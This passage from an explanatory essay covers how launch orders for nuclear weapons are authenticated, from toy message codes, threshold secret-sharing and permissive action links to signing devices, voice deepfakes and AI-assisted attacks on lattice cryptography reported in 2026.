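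A rival state in peacetime has no launch order to examine, so it would want evidence about how the system normally works, above all that no launch can happen unless a person acts and that this person could refuse. The state being asked may hesitate to provide this evidence because, as McMullen feared, showing that crews can refuse might encourage an enemy to hope that they would. Watching from outside would not be enough. In November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what seemed to be an unremarkable test, without realising how the second had received its launch order. Blair later learned from people who had worked on the system that the Soviet military had been rehearsing its automatic launch procedure, and that the first missile had relayed the order to the second.

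## What a valid code or signature proves

A launch crew that checks a code is testing only the first of the six claims, authenticity. Cryptographers can calculate quite precisely how strong that test is.

### A launch order in three digits

In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Ross Anderson uses a toy code to show how such a test works and how it can fail. A commander and a subordinate have only two possible orders, "Attack Russia" and "Attack China", and agree to send them as numbers from 000 to 999. They share a secret key with two parts. The first part determines which order is an even number and which is odd. The second part is a remainder, say 12, and a message is genuine only if dividing it by 337 leaves that remainder.

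Suppose even numbers mean Russia and odd numbers mean China. The commander can then send 012 or 686 for Russia and 349 for China, because these are the only numbers in the range that leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 337.

Suppose an enemy has taken over the radio link and knows the scheme but not the key. If the enemy has seen no messages, they can only guess. There are 337 possible remainders, so any number they send has about a 1 in 337 chance of passing. They also don't know whether a number that passes would mean Russia or China, so their chance of forging a particular order is half that.

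Once the commander sends 012 and the enemy realises that it means Russia, the enemy can turn it into an order to strike China. Adding 337 to a number leaves the remainder the same but turns even into odd, so the enemy replaces 012 with 349. The subordinate finds the correct remainder, and the missiles go to China. Cryptographers call this substitution, and they call a forgery sent before any genuine message impersonation. The toy code is fairly good against impersonation but useless against substitution.

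The subordinate did nothing wrong. The remainder shows that the sender knew a secret, but the secret is the same for every order, so it cannot show that the commander chose this one. A password has the same limit. So do the sealed cards in the submarine procedure that Arms Control Wonk described, because a machine printed their characters long before anyone knew what the order would be. Matching characters are good evidence about the sender, but something else has to protect the text of the order, and public accounts do not describe it.

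### A tag that depends on the order

The standard repair is to calculate the authentication tag from the order itself:

tag = a × order + b (mod 337)

Here "mod 337" means keeping only the remainder after division by 337. The commander and subordinate share two secret numbers, a and b, which they pick at random from 0 to 336 and use for only one message. If a is 50 and b is 100, order 1 gets the tag 150 and order 2 gets the tag 200. The commander sends "1, 150". The subordinate repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if the answer is also 150.

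An enemy who sees this message learns that a + b leaves a remainder of 150. But 337 different pairs of numbers fit that fact, because a could be anything and b would make up the difference. The tag on order 2 is 2a + b, which is the same as 150 + a, so each possible value of a leads to a different tag:

| If a were | b would be | Tag on order 1 | Tag on order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
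| 1 | 149 | 150 | 151 |
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 336 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

The enemy has no reason to prefer one row to another, so their chance of forging order 2 is 1 in 337, the same as before they saw anything.

This depends on using the key only once. If the commander also sent "2, 200" under the same key, the enemy could subtract one tag from the other to find that a is 50, and then that b is 100. They could compute the valid tag for any order, such as 250 for order 3.

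The choice of a prime, 337, also matters. Suppose the officers had used 336 instead, and the enemy wanted to turn order 1 into order 3. The two tags would differ by 2a, which is always even, so the enemy would have only 168 tags to choose from and twice the chance of success. Order numbers must also stay below 337, because order 338 would get the same tag as order 1.

A 1 in 337 chance of forgery is too high for a nuclear weapon, but a larger prime, of 39 digits, reduces it to about 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the same level for GCM, a very common encryption method that grew out of research on these codes. The receiver also has to limit guesses, because each rejected tag rules out one possibility. An enemy who could try ten tags on the toy scheme would have a 10 in 337 chance of success.

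A tag protects only messages that arrive. An enemy who cannot alter an order may still be able to block it, and the crew would then have no tag to check.

### Old orders that still pass

If an enemy records a genuine order and its authentication tag and retransmits both a month later, the tag will still pass verification, even though the sender no longer wants anyone to act on the order.

One-time keys prevent most attempts to reuse an old order. Once a crew has accepted an order under one key, it crosses that key off and refuses any further order that uses it. Headquarters would probably send a launch order over several channels in case some had failed, so a crew may receive the same order more than once. Crews therefore need a rule for treating an exact copy as the same order rather than a new one.

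Serial numbers do a similar job in systems that use one key for many messages. The sender numbers each message, and the crew rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The tag has to cover the serial number as well as the order, or an enemy could renumber an old message. In the toy scheme, a sender could write serial number 4 and order 1 together as 41, which gets the tag 128. Changing the serial number to 5 would make the message 51, which needs the tag 291. The crew can also tell from a gap in the numbers that a message is missing, but not whether it was an order, a cancellation or a routine test.

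Neither method helps if the crew never received the original. An enemy could hold up an order on its way to a submarine and release it two days later, after the crisis has passed. The crew would not have used the key or seen the serial number, so the order would look new. An expiry time solves this, as long as the tag covers it and the crew has a trustworthy clock. The American launch message reportedly includes a launch time, which may partly serve the same purpose.

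Somebody still has to choose how long an order stays valid, because mathematics cannot settle that question. The choice is another case of the "always/never" conflict. If the period is too short, crews will reject real orders that came by a slow route, and if it is too long, an order can take effect after the President has changed their mind.

### Convincing the crew and convincing everyone else

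Anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A crew needs the key, a and b, to confirm that order 1 should have the tag 150, and can use the same two numbers to calculate that order 2 should have the tag 200. A correct tag is still useful to the crew because they know they did not write the message themselves, so someone else with the key must have sent it.

An investigator who has a launch order with a valid tag, and the key to check it, can't tell from these who wrote the order. Headquarters might have sent it, or the crew might have launched without an order and written this one afterwards.

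In a digital signature scheme, headquarters signs the order with a private key, and the crew checks the signature with a public key, which need not be secret. The public key cannot be used to make a signature, so an investigator can rule out the crew as its source. A rival state could check the same signature if it had the public key and good reason to believe whose key it was.

Signatures also limit the damage if an enemy captures a submarine, because an enemy who finds only public keys aboard cannot forge orders. With a shared secret key, the enemy could forge orders to every other unit that uses it. Headquarters can prevent this by giving each unit its own secret key, but it must then calculate a separate tag for each unit.

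Adding a digital signature could make a launch message much longer. A launch message is reportedly about 150 characters long. Written in letters and digits, a 128-bit tag takes about 25 characters and a common type of elliptic-curve signature takes about 100. A signature under ML-DSA, the main new American standard meant to resist quantum computers, takes roughly 3,750 characters even in its smallest version. That length could be a serious problem on the slow radio links that reach submerged submarines. Headquarters could avoid the problem by sending the crew a short tag and keeping a signed copy for investigators, but the crew would then be unable to check the signature.

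Some evidence suggests that people wanted cryptographic signatures for nuclear weapons before the public had heard of such signatures. *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) reports a theory of the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. In 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that new locks for nuclear weapons "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". Bellovin takes the word "deter" to mean that the government wanted to be able to identify whoever had ordered a launch. He thinks this led the National Security Agency (NSA) to invent public-key cryptography years before academics published it in 1976.

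Jim Frazer, who had recently retired from the NSA, said at a meeting in 1993 that Kennedy's order was the basis for the agency's invention. The rest of the theory is more speculative, because censors removed most of the text around Wiesner's sentence and a lock can deter people simply by being hard to open.

Even when a signature is valid, the key's owner can claim that someone stole the key. Engineers faced this problem when they designed earthquake sensors to detect secret nuclear tests under a test ban treaty. As *Nuclear Command and Control* explains, neither side trusted the other, and there was no third party that both trusted. The sensors would also send about 100 million bits of data a day, so the designers chose signatures over one-time tags. But a country that disliked a reading could have claimed that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged the reading. The designers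 therefore had each sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed the sensor, so that no official ever held the key.

A valid signature on a launch order proves only that someone or something used the private key. How closely that key is tied to one person depends on the hardware that holds it. Because nobody can physically seal a President in with the key, a President could still disown an order by claiming that someone or something else signed it.

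### Dividing a code among several people

In the late 1970s, American officials worried that a Soviet strike might kill the President and every lawful successor, leaving the weapons intact but useless. One solution was a backup system that would let several office holders or commanders arm a weapon together. The difficulty was doing this without giving any one of them the code.

Giving each of two officers half the digits of a code is a poor way to divide it. If the code has 12 digits, either officer has only a million possibilities left to try, instead of a trillion. It is safer to give them two random-looking numbers that add up to the code, since neither number reveals anything alone. But then both officers must cooperate, and *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that a government cannot be sure that the people on duty will agree to start a nuclear war "without discussion or query".

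George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method in 1979, now known as a threshold scheme. Shamir's version can be worked by hand for three people, any two of whom can recover the secret. Let the secret be 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and writes:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

Each share is a point on this line. When x is 1, the line's value is 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11, so the first share is (1,1). The other two are (2,6) and (3,0). The secret is the line's value when x is 0, and nobody receives that point.

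Two points determine a line. The holders of (1,1) and (2,6) see that the value rises by 5 when x rises by 1, so the value at x = 0 is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 in arithmetic mod 11. The holders of (2,6) and (3,0) find the same slope, since 0 − 6 = −6 is also 5 mod 11, and so do the holders of (1,1) and (3,0).

Someone who holds only the point (1,1) cannot work out the secret, because a line can be drawn from that point to any of the 11 possible secrets. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1; if it were 2, the slope would be 10, and so on. Every secret remains equally likely, provided that the random slope could have been any number from 0 to 10. If the scheme ruled out a slope of 0, for instance, the holder would know that the secret was not 1.

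A government might want to give some people more weight than others. In Anderson's hypothetical example, Britain wants a weapon to be usable after the Prime Minister is assassinated if two cabinet ministers agree, or three generals, or one minister and two generals. The code is a point on the vertical axis of a three-dimensional graph. The designer draws a random line through that point and gives each minister a point on the line, then draws a random plane containing the line and gives each general a point on the plane.

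Suppose the code is 7, the height of the point (0,0,7), and the plane contains every point whose height is 7 plus the sum of its first two coordinates. Two ministers hold the points (1,2,10) and (2,4,13). Moving along the line from the second point to the first lowers the height by 3, and repeating that step leads to (0,0,7), whose height is the code.

Three generals might hold (3,1,11), (1,5,13) and (4,4,15). No two of these points lead to the code, but all three together fix the plane, and the plane crosses the vertical axis at 7. A minister can replace one of the generals, because the ministers' line lies in the same plane. A minister and one general have only two points between them, and many different planes pass through two points, so they cannot find the code. (A real scheme would use remainders here as well, because ordinary numbers can give away hints.)

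### Several shares and several decisions

If a weapon unlocks under a two-of-three scheme and nobody kept a copy of the whole code, at least two shares were used to unlock it. Concluding that two people decided to use the weapon takes several further steps.

A valid code doesn't prove that two people took part, because one person might have held both shares. *Nuclear Command and Control* warns that a commander's death must not leave the deputy holding two shares, and says that banks have the same problem when staff delegate their duties. The recovered code also doesn't show who took part, because every pair of shares in the worked example gives the same code, 7.

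The shares don't show what the holders agreed to, either. A code that unlocks a weapon is usually the same whatever the target, so two people might combine their shares for one strike and have the weapon used for another. Once they have combined them, anyone who saw the code can reuse it without them until someone changes it.

Threshold signatures, a later development of the same idea, solve some of these problems. The holders use their shares to sign one particular order without ever assembling the whole private key, and the signature works only for the text of that order. In many of these schemes, the signature still does not reveal which holders took part. If investigators needed to know that, each person would have to sign the order separately, which would make the message longer.

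None of this shows that the people involved thought independently. If one person misses an error 1 time in 10, five people will all miss it only 1 time in 100,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If all five make the same mistake for the same reason, the chance is still 1 in 10. Anderson uses the 1 in 100,000 calculation to introduce the mistaken flight of live warheads to Louisiana in 2007, when airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. Similarly, two officers who combine their shares after reading the same misleading summary have made the same mistake for the same reason.

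Shares give their holders some power to refuse. If a weapon needs k of n shares, stopping it takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is two in a two-of-three scheme. In an American missile squadron, where two votes are enough to launch, four of the five crews would have to refuse. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, military schemes typically need only two shares, with enough holders that two should survive the fighting and be ready to act. This protects against one rogue officer and against heavy losses, but it gives one reluctant officer very little power to stop a launch.

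A holder can also refuse without admitting it. Suppose the second holder gives a false share, (2,7) instead of (2,6), to the holder of (1,1). They will calculate 6, the weapon will stay locked, and the first holder won't know whether the fault is in a share or the equipment. If the third holder joins in, the three points will not fit on one line, which shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. Designers can add checks that identify a false share, but whether they should do so depends on how much they want an officer to be able to refuse secretly.

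### What more computing power could break

The one-time tag and the threshold scheme have an unusual property called unconditional security, which means that no future computer or mathematical discovery can weaken them if users follow the rules. An enemy with unlimited computing power could list all 337 possible keys, but the list would not help, because every possible tag on order 2 would fit one of them. Similarly, a single share in the threshold scheme fits every possible secret.

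Users need a fresh random key for every message, and someone has to deliver all the keys in advance and keep them secret until they are needed. That is reasonable for a nuclear force, which sends few launch orders and already takes sealed cards to its submarines, but it would be unworkable for the internet. Unconditional security also doesn't help if somebody photographs the keys or a faulty machine prints predictable ones.

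Public-key signatures can never be unconditionally secure, because anyone with unlimited computing power could try every possible private key until one matched the public key. Signatures are safe only because this would take far too long and nobody has found a quick alternative, though mathematicians have not proved that none exists.

Most everyday tags fall between the two. They use one secret key for many messages, so their security also rests on unproved assumptions, but not on the problems behind public-key systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, does not plan to replace all of its shared-key methods. It believes that those with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers would also meet at least the lowest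 of its categories for resisting quantum computers. NIST does want to retire the public-key methods now in wide use.

A real command system would probably combine these kinds of security. The US already seems to use public-key cryptography for at least one related job. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a technician who changes a weapon's battery may need a code for that weapon, but must not be able to derive from it a code that unlocks every weapon. American systems use public-key methods to make the calculation run in one direction only. The chapter doesn't name the methods, and it describes codes for weapons, not the messages that carry launch orders.

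### The discoveries of late 2026

The difference between proved and unproved security became much more important in 2026, when AI systems began finding weaknesses that human experts had missed. In July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. A researcher had developed the attack with one of the company's models. It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although experts had already examined the scheme for two years. The review process worked as intended, since it exposed the weakness before anyone was using HAWK, but the experts' failed attacks had been weak evidence that the scheme was secure.

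On 30 November Anthropic released four papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, and NIST published two standards based on them in 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties set up a shared key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that keeps the keys small.

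An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. Researchers had believed these problems were much harder.

A method can be faster in this sense and still be useless at the sizes people need. Suppose an old method takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n<sup>2</sup>. The new method is vastly faster for large n, but slower for every n up to 18. The lattice attack has a similar problem on an enormous scale. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who took part in the outside review, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic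 has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the same number as a count of quantum bits, which is probably a mistake, but the attack is impossible in practice either way.

That review came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Anthropic had shown its results to several of them on 16 November. *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (IT-Administrator, 2026) describes their assessment in detail. It depends on how the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are made stronger. A designer can enlarge each structured block or use more blocks of the same size. Under the new attack, enlarging the blocks adds much less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks, so their stronger versions avoid this particular problem.

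The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, and says the main question is whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. This has led to a second group of attacks, on structured lattices, which need no quantum computer and in theory run slightly faster than exponential time.

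Anthropic reached much the same view as the panel. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said it still considered the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available, but that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

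Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, points out that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a scheme that relies on it. A proof that an algorithm works can be correct without showing how much computing the algorithm would need against real keys.

After the attack on its new standards, NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them and would publish a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It gave no dates. The panel still favoured the faster move because a quantum computer could break the older systems "with far fewer quantum resources", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. It also advised organisations to combine methods based on different kinds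 of mathematics and to build systems in which they can replace any one method quickly.

A second announcement that week was more worrying and much less clear. On 2 December the NSA said AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it said recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true if the threat is serious but still some way off, or affects only some systems, though ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treats them as contradictory.

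The lattice papers do not seem to explain the warning, because they concern the new standards, which the NSA was urging people to adopt. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the two matters separate, and that the discoveries behind the NSA's warning are unpublished. The NSA's guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken. According to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, it even suggests a larger version of RSA, an older method, as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet switch.

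None of these statements mentions nuclear codes. The NSA addressed its advice to operators of national security systems, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that this category includes military command and control. But the category is very broad, and the public does not know which methods protect launch orders, so the advisory does not show whether nuclear codes are at risk.

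The discoveries strengthen the case for using one-time tags between headquarters and crews in a new system, since no advance in mathematics can affect such tags. Investigators and rival states would still need signatures, and for those the panel's advice about combining methods seems sensible. Headquarters could sign each order twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a hash-based signature. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the new attack does not affect SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard. If a valid order needed both signatures, a forger would have to break two unrelated systems. However, the second signature would make the order longer, and a fault in either could block a genuine order.

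The two audiences also need their evidence to last for different lengths of time. A crew needs a signature to be unforgeable only until the order expires, but a court or a historian may still rely on it ten years later. Once anyone can forge a 2026 signature, a signed order from 2026 no longer proves much unless separate evidence shows that it existed before the method failed.

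## Hardware that ties a code to a person and a weapon

A code or signature is good evidence only if the weapon will not work without it and nobody but the leader can produce it. American engineers have worked on tying the code to the weapon since the early 1960s, with considerable success. Tying it to the leader is harder, because leaders can lose cards, give in to threats or approve the wrong order.

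### Coded locks in Europe

Around 1960, American inspectors visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off. The only visible American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked a sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot left without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

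On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, or NSAM 160, which survives as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It committed the United States to buying coded locks for all the nuclear weapons it sent to NATO commands, including those that American troops would use. In an attached memo, Jerome Wiesner listed four aims that such a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

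1. stopping a single mentally ill person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. stopping American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
4. making weapons useless to anyone who seized them by force

Wiesner thought existing measures already offered some protection against a disturbed individual. Engineers could not fully protect a stolen weapon until they could make it destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock. Kennedy chose the largest of the five programmes Wiesner had priced. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

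Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, emphasises two of the government's worries: that allies had physical possession of American weapons, and that a Soviet invasion might overrun weapons near the front. Bellovin says the locks had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". This is true of missile crews in the United States, whom Kennedy's order did not cover, but Wiesner's list includes American troops in Europe. Many American officers disliked the locks, partly because they feared a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They eventually accepted the locks because they could safely station locked weapons closer to the front.

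Wiesner also noted in his memo that the military could keep the combination at "any echelon of command", and in an emergency could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The same caveat applies to every later lock. A lock transfers control from the people who have the weapon to the people who have the code, but someone still has to decide who gets the code.

### From combination locks to 12-digit codes

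These locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. Some of the earliest were mechanical combination locks that covered the socket for an arming plug. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed, and later models took six or 12 digits. About half the locks were still mechanical in 1981, according to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004).

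A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a patient thief could try them all. Newer weapons permanently disable themselves after too many wrong codes. If the limit is ten, the thief's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with four digits, 1 in 100,000 with six and 1 in 100 billion with 12. Some six-digit models accept any of six different codes, which lets headquarters unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. This multiplies the thief's chance by six, to about 1 in 17,000.

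A thief might also try to bypass the lock, so designers put it deep inside the weapon. Some weapons also have what the Department of Defense calls an active protection system, which senses attempts to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys those parts. Guards can also disable some weapons by hand. Bellovin concludes that a skilled person could have bypassed the early locks, with difficulty, but that the newest type appears to be secure against this.

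Someone also has to create, deliver and change the codes. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes the equipment that Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the locks, built for this. The field version fits into a case the size of a small suitcase and can change a weapon's code in encrypted form, so that nobody sees the code. The system's software is about 160,000 lines long, so the security of the locks now depends on programmers as well as on the people who guard the codes.

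### The launch code that was all zeros

A PAL protects the warhead or bomb itself. Missiles and bombers have separate coded switches, which prevent a crew without the code from launching the missile or using the bomber's weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists PALs as features of the warhead and the code needed to launch a land-based missile as a feature of the wider weapon system. If thieves removed a warhead from its missile, they would leave the coded switch behind, and only a PAL would still block them from using the warhead.

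In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) reports that Strategic Air Command set the locks on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, all to 00000000. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, and he writes that crews had a launch checklist step to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, told Blair that he had personally made sure the Air Force installed the locks. He said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him the code.

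The US military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) disputed this, citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight dials, normally "set at 00000000", and a switch that the crew turned to unlock the missiles. Its checklist has no step for entering a code. Unlock codes first appear in the March 1978 edition.

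The denial may be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel, so the zeros could have been a dial setting that released a stored code. But this would hardly help the Air Force's case, because the crew would still have had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability", and sending it in the emergency action message instead.

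According to the official history, the change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one member of each crew sleep on duty. With only one officer awake, it could no longer rely on two people watching each other, so it needed a lock that worked. Bellovin suggests instead that the Air Force was responding to a 1977 article, co-written by Blair, which warned that terrorists might seize a launch centre.

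Bellovin's main correction to Blair's essay is that this switch was not a PAL, because it controlled the missile and was not part of the warhead. The zeros are therefore not evidence about the locks that Kennedy ordered for Europe. Defense Department documents also use the term loosely, though. A 1963 memo that postponed a decision on fitting the missiles with locks is titled *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Department of Defense, 1963), and the department's current handbook defines a PAL as a device that prevents "arming and/or launching".

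### What an open lock proves

Until 1977, a crew could unlock a Minuteman missile by turning a switch. Since then, the crew has needed a code from outside. That is an improvement, but the code does not come from the President, whose card serves only for identification. An open lock proves only that someone entered the right code. To conclude that a leader supplied it, an investigator would need to know who else had the code and what procedure they followed before releasing it.

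A code also stops being useful evidence of authorisation once people have used it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike than before it. This is presumably partly because some crews would already have received valid codes for the locks. Giving each group of weapons its own code limits this problem, because a code sent for one strike does not unlock the rest of the arsenal.

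The "human intent" signal that a person must enter to arm a modern American warhead has a similar weakness. It is a pattern of 24 bits, so random electrical noise would match it about once in 17 million attempts, and a single wrong bit locks the device. Bellovin points out that the pattern is not secret. It is meant to distinguish a deliberate act from lightning or a fire, so it offers no protection against an unauthorised person who knows it. The warhead also could not distinguish a pattern entered by a person from one sent by a computer connected to the controls, and only rules and inspections prevent someone from connecting one.

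### Keys made inside the warhead

A hacker could steal unlock codes kept on a computer. In *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, a report for Sandia, Forden (2019) assumes that intruders will eventually get into the command network. Forden proposes that each warhead generate its own key when needed, so that there is no stored copy to steal.

The design uses an ordinary memory chip. When the chip powers up, each of its memory cells settles at either 0 or 1. Tiny irregularities from the factory determine which, so one chip produces nearly the same pattern every time, and no other chip produces that pattern. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. An order would then travel as follows:

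1. The warhead turns its chip's pattern into a private key and a public key, and sends only the public key to headquarters. It does not save the private key.
2. To send an order, headquarters encrypts it with the warhead's public key and signs it with its own private key.
3. The warhead switches on the chip again, recreates its private key, decrypts the order and checks the signature.

The cells start in nearly the same pattern each time, but one wrong bit produces a completely different key, so the chip has to correct errors. For example, suppose five cells start as 10110 and the warhead needs to recover a 1 from them later. The chip compares 10110 with 11111, which is the 1 repeated five times, and records that they differ in the second and fifth places. Next time, one cell comes up wrong and the chip reads 10010. Reversing the second and fifth digits gives 11011, and the majority is still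 1. A thief who read the record couldn't tell whether the bit was 1 or 0, as long as each cell was equally likely to start as 0 or 1, because the cells could have been 10110, which would mean a 1, or 01001, which would mean a 0.

In this scheme, a hacker who copied every warhead key at headquarters would have only public keys, which cannot decrypt or sign an order. The most valuable remaining secret would be the private key headquarters uses to sign orders. Forden says that this key needs extreme care and might come from a similar chip. The report leaves some engineering questions open, including whether the chips would stay stable over a warhead's lifetime. Engineers had already built a prototype PAL that used public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

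Forden says the scheme would not stop hackers from convincing leaders that an attack was under way. It also does not show who used the key at headquarters, because a chip produces the same key for anyone who can switch it on.

### Linking the key to a leader

The President's code card is the simplest link between a secret and a person. It works without power or software, and an officer can check the code by ear. But a card is easy to lose. After the 1981 assassination attempt on Ronald Reagan, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin, according to Knight-Boyle. Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaners in a suit. Anyone who found the card could read it and put it back without leaving a trace.

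A signing device, a small, separate computer that holds a private key and never releases it, would be harder to copy. It receives an order, signs it and returns the signature, which is valid only for that order. A thief would have to take the device itself, and the owner would probably notice. The device should not share a network with other computers, because its designers have to assume, as Forden does, that intruders will eventually get in.

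A PIN adds evidence that whoever holds the device also knows a secret. A biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, adds evidence that a particular person is physically present. A witness in the same room can recognise the leader and watch what happens. The table shows how each check can fail.

| Check | Theft | Coercion | Delegation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code card | A glance is enough to copy it | The leader can read it out under threat | An aide can read it out | An impostor with the code may pass |
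| Signing device | The thief needs the device | It works normally under threat | An aide can use it | An impostor needs the device |
| PIN | Someone can watch the leader type it | The leader can reveal it | The leader can share it | Anyone who knows it passes |
| Biometric check | The leader cannot replace a copied fingerprint | It may work on an unwilling person | Hard, unless the aide's details are also on file | A good copy of a face, finger or voice may pass |
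| Witness in the room | Does not apply | The witness may notice, or face the same threat | The witness can see who acts | Hard, unless the witness is helping |

Biometric checks have their own "always/never" problem. The scanner compares the person with a stored record and accepts anyone who is similar enough. If designers require a closer match, the scanner will reject more impostors, but it will also reject the leader more often, especially one with burns or a bandaged face. Adding a second check, such as a PIN, makes this trade-off easier to manage. Suppose designers loosen a face scanner until it accepts 1 stranger in 1,000, so that it almost never rejects the President. A thief who had the device and three guesses at a six-digit PIN would still have only about 3 chances in a billion of passing both checks. This assumes the thief hasn't seen the President enter the PIN, but someone close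 enough to steal the device may well have.

Coercion is harder, because the right person is using the right device. Some security systems have a duress PIN, a second number that appears to work normally but raises a silent alarm. It might help a kidnapped leader, but a frightened leader who confused the two numbers during a real attack could cause officers to distrust a genuine order.

A witness in the room can provide evidence that no device can, such as whether the leader seems confused, is being threatened or read the order before approving it. A second signing device would let the military aide who carries the football sign a short statement of what they saw. If a launch required the aide's signature, the aide would have a veto, which American policy gives to nobody. Making the statement optional would avoid this. A missing statement would then be a warning sign to investigators but would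 not delay the order.

### A familiar voice on a conference call

Officers on the emergency conference line may know the President's voice well, and recognising it has presumably served as an informal check alongside the code card. AI has made that check much less reliable. In 2025 someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to obtain information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute. AP describes another fake from that year, in which Rubio appeared to say he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink satellite internet. The Cipher Brief warns that criminals can exploit banks' reliance on voices to identify customers.

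To order a launch, an impostor would need the President's code, access to the secure line and a voice that sounded like the President's. Software can now imitate that voice, so the officers would lose a check that might have exposed the theft of the code card.

Altered recordings could also make a genuine leader seem unfit. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), guidance from the US government, describes how simply slowing down a video can make the speaker sound drunk. If an enemy could do this to a live call, officers might hesitate to carry out a lawful order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025) lists AI impersonation among the technical threats to crisis communications, along with breaches of authentication and cyberattacks.

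Officers could guard against a faked voice by relying on the signing device for proof of identity. The officer on the line would read out a random number, and the President would enter it into the device, which would sign the number together with the order. An impostor could not prepare that signature in advance, because nobody would know the number until the officer chose it. Officers would still need the conversation to judge whether the President understood the order, and a convincing fake could mislead them about that. An impostor could also pose as the officer and persuade the real President to sign something.

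### Option A on the screen, option B in the signature

Suppose the President chooses option A, a strike on one airfield. A staff computer displays "Option A" for approval. But an intruder has altered the computer so that it sends the signing device an order for option B, a strike on forty targets. The device has a keypad and a face scanner but no screen. The President enters the PIN, the scan matches, and the device signs option B.

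Every check succeeds because the signature is valid, the key never left the device, and the person entitled to decide approved the order personally. Of the six claims, authenticity, entitlement and a personal act hold, but understanding does not. A witness looking at the same large screen would honestly report that the President had approved option A.

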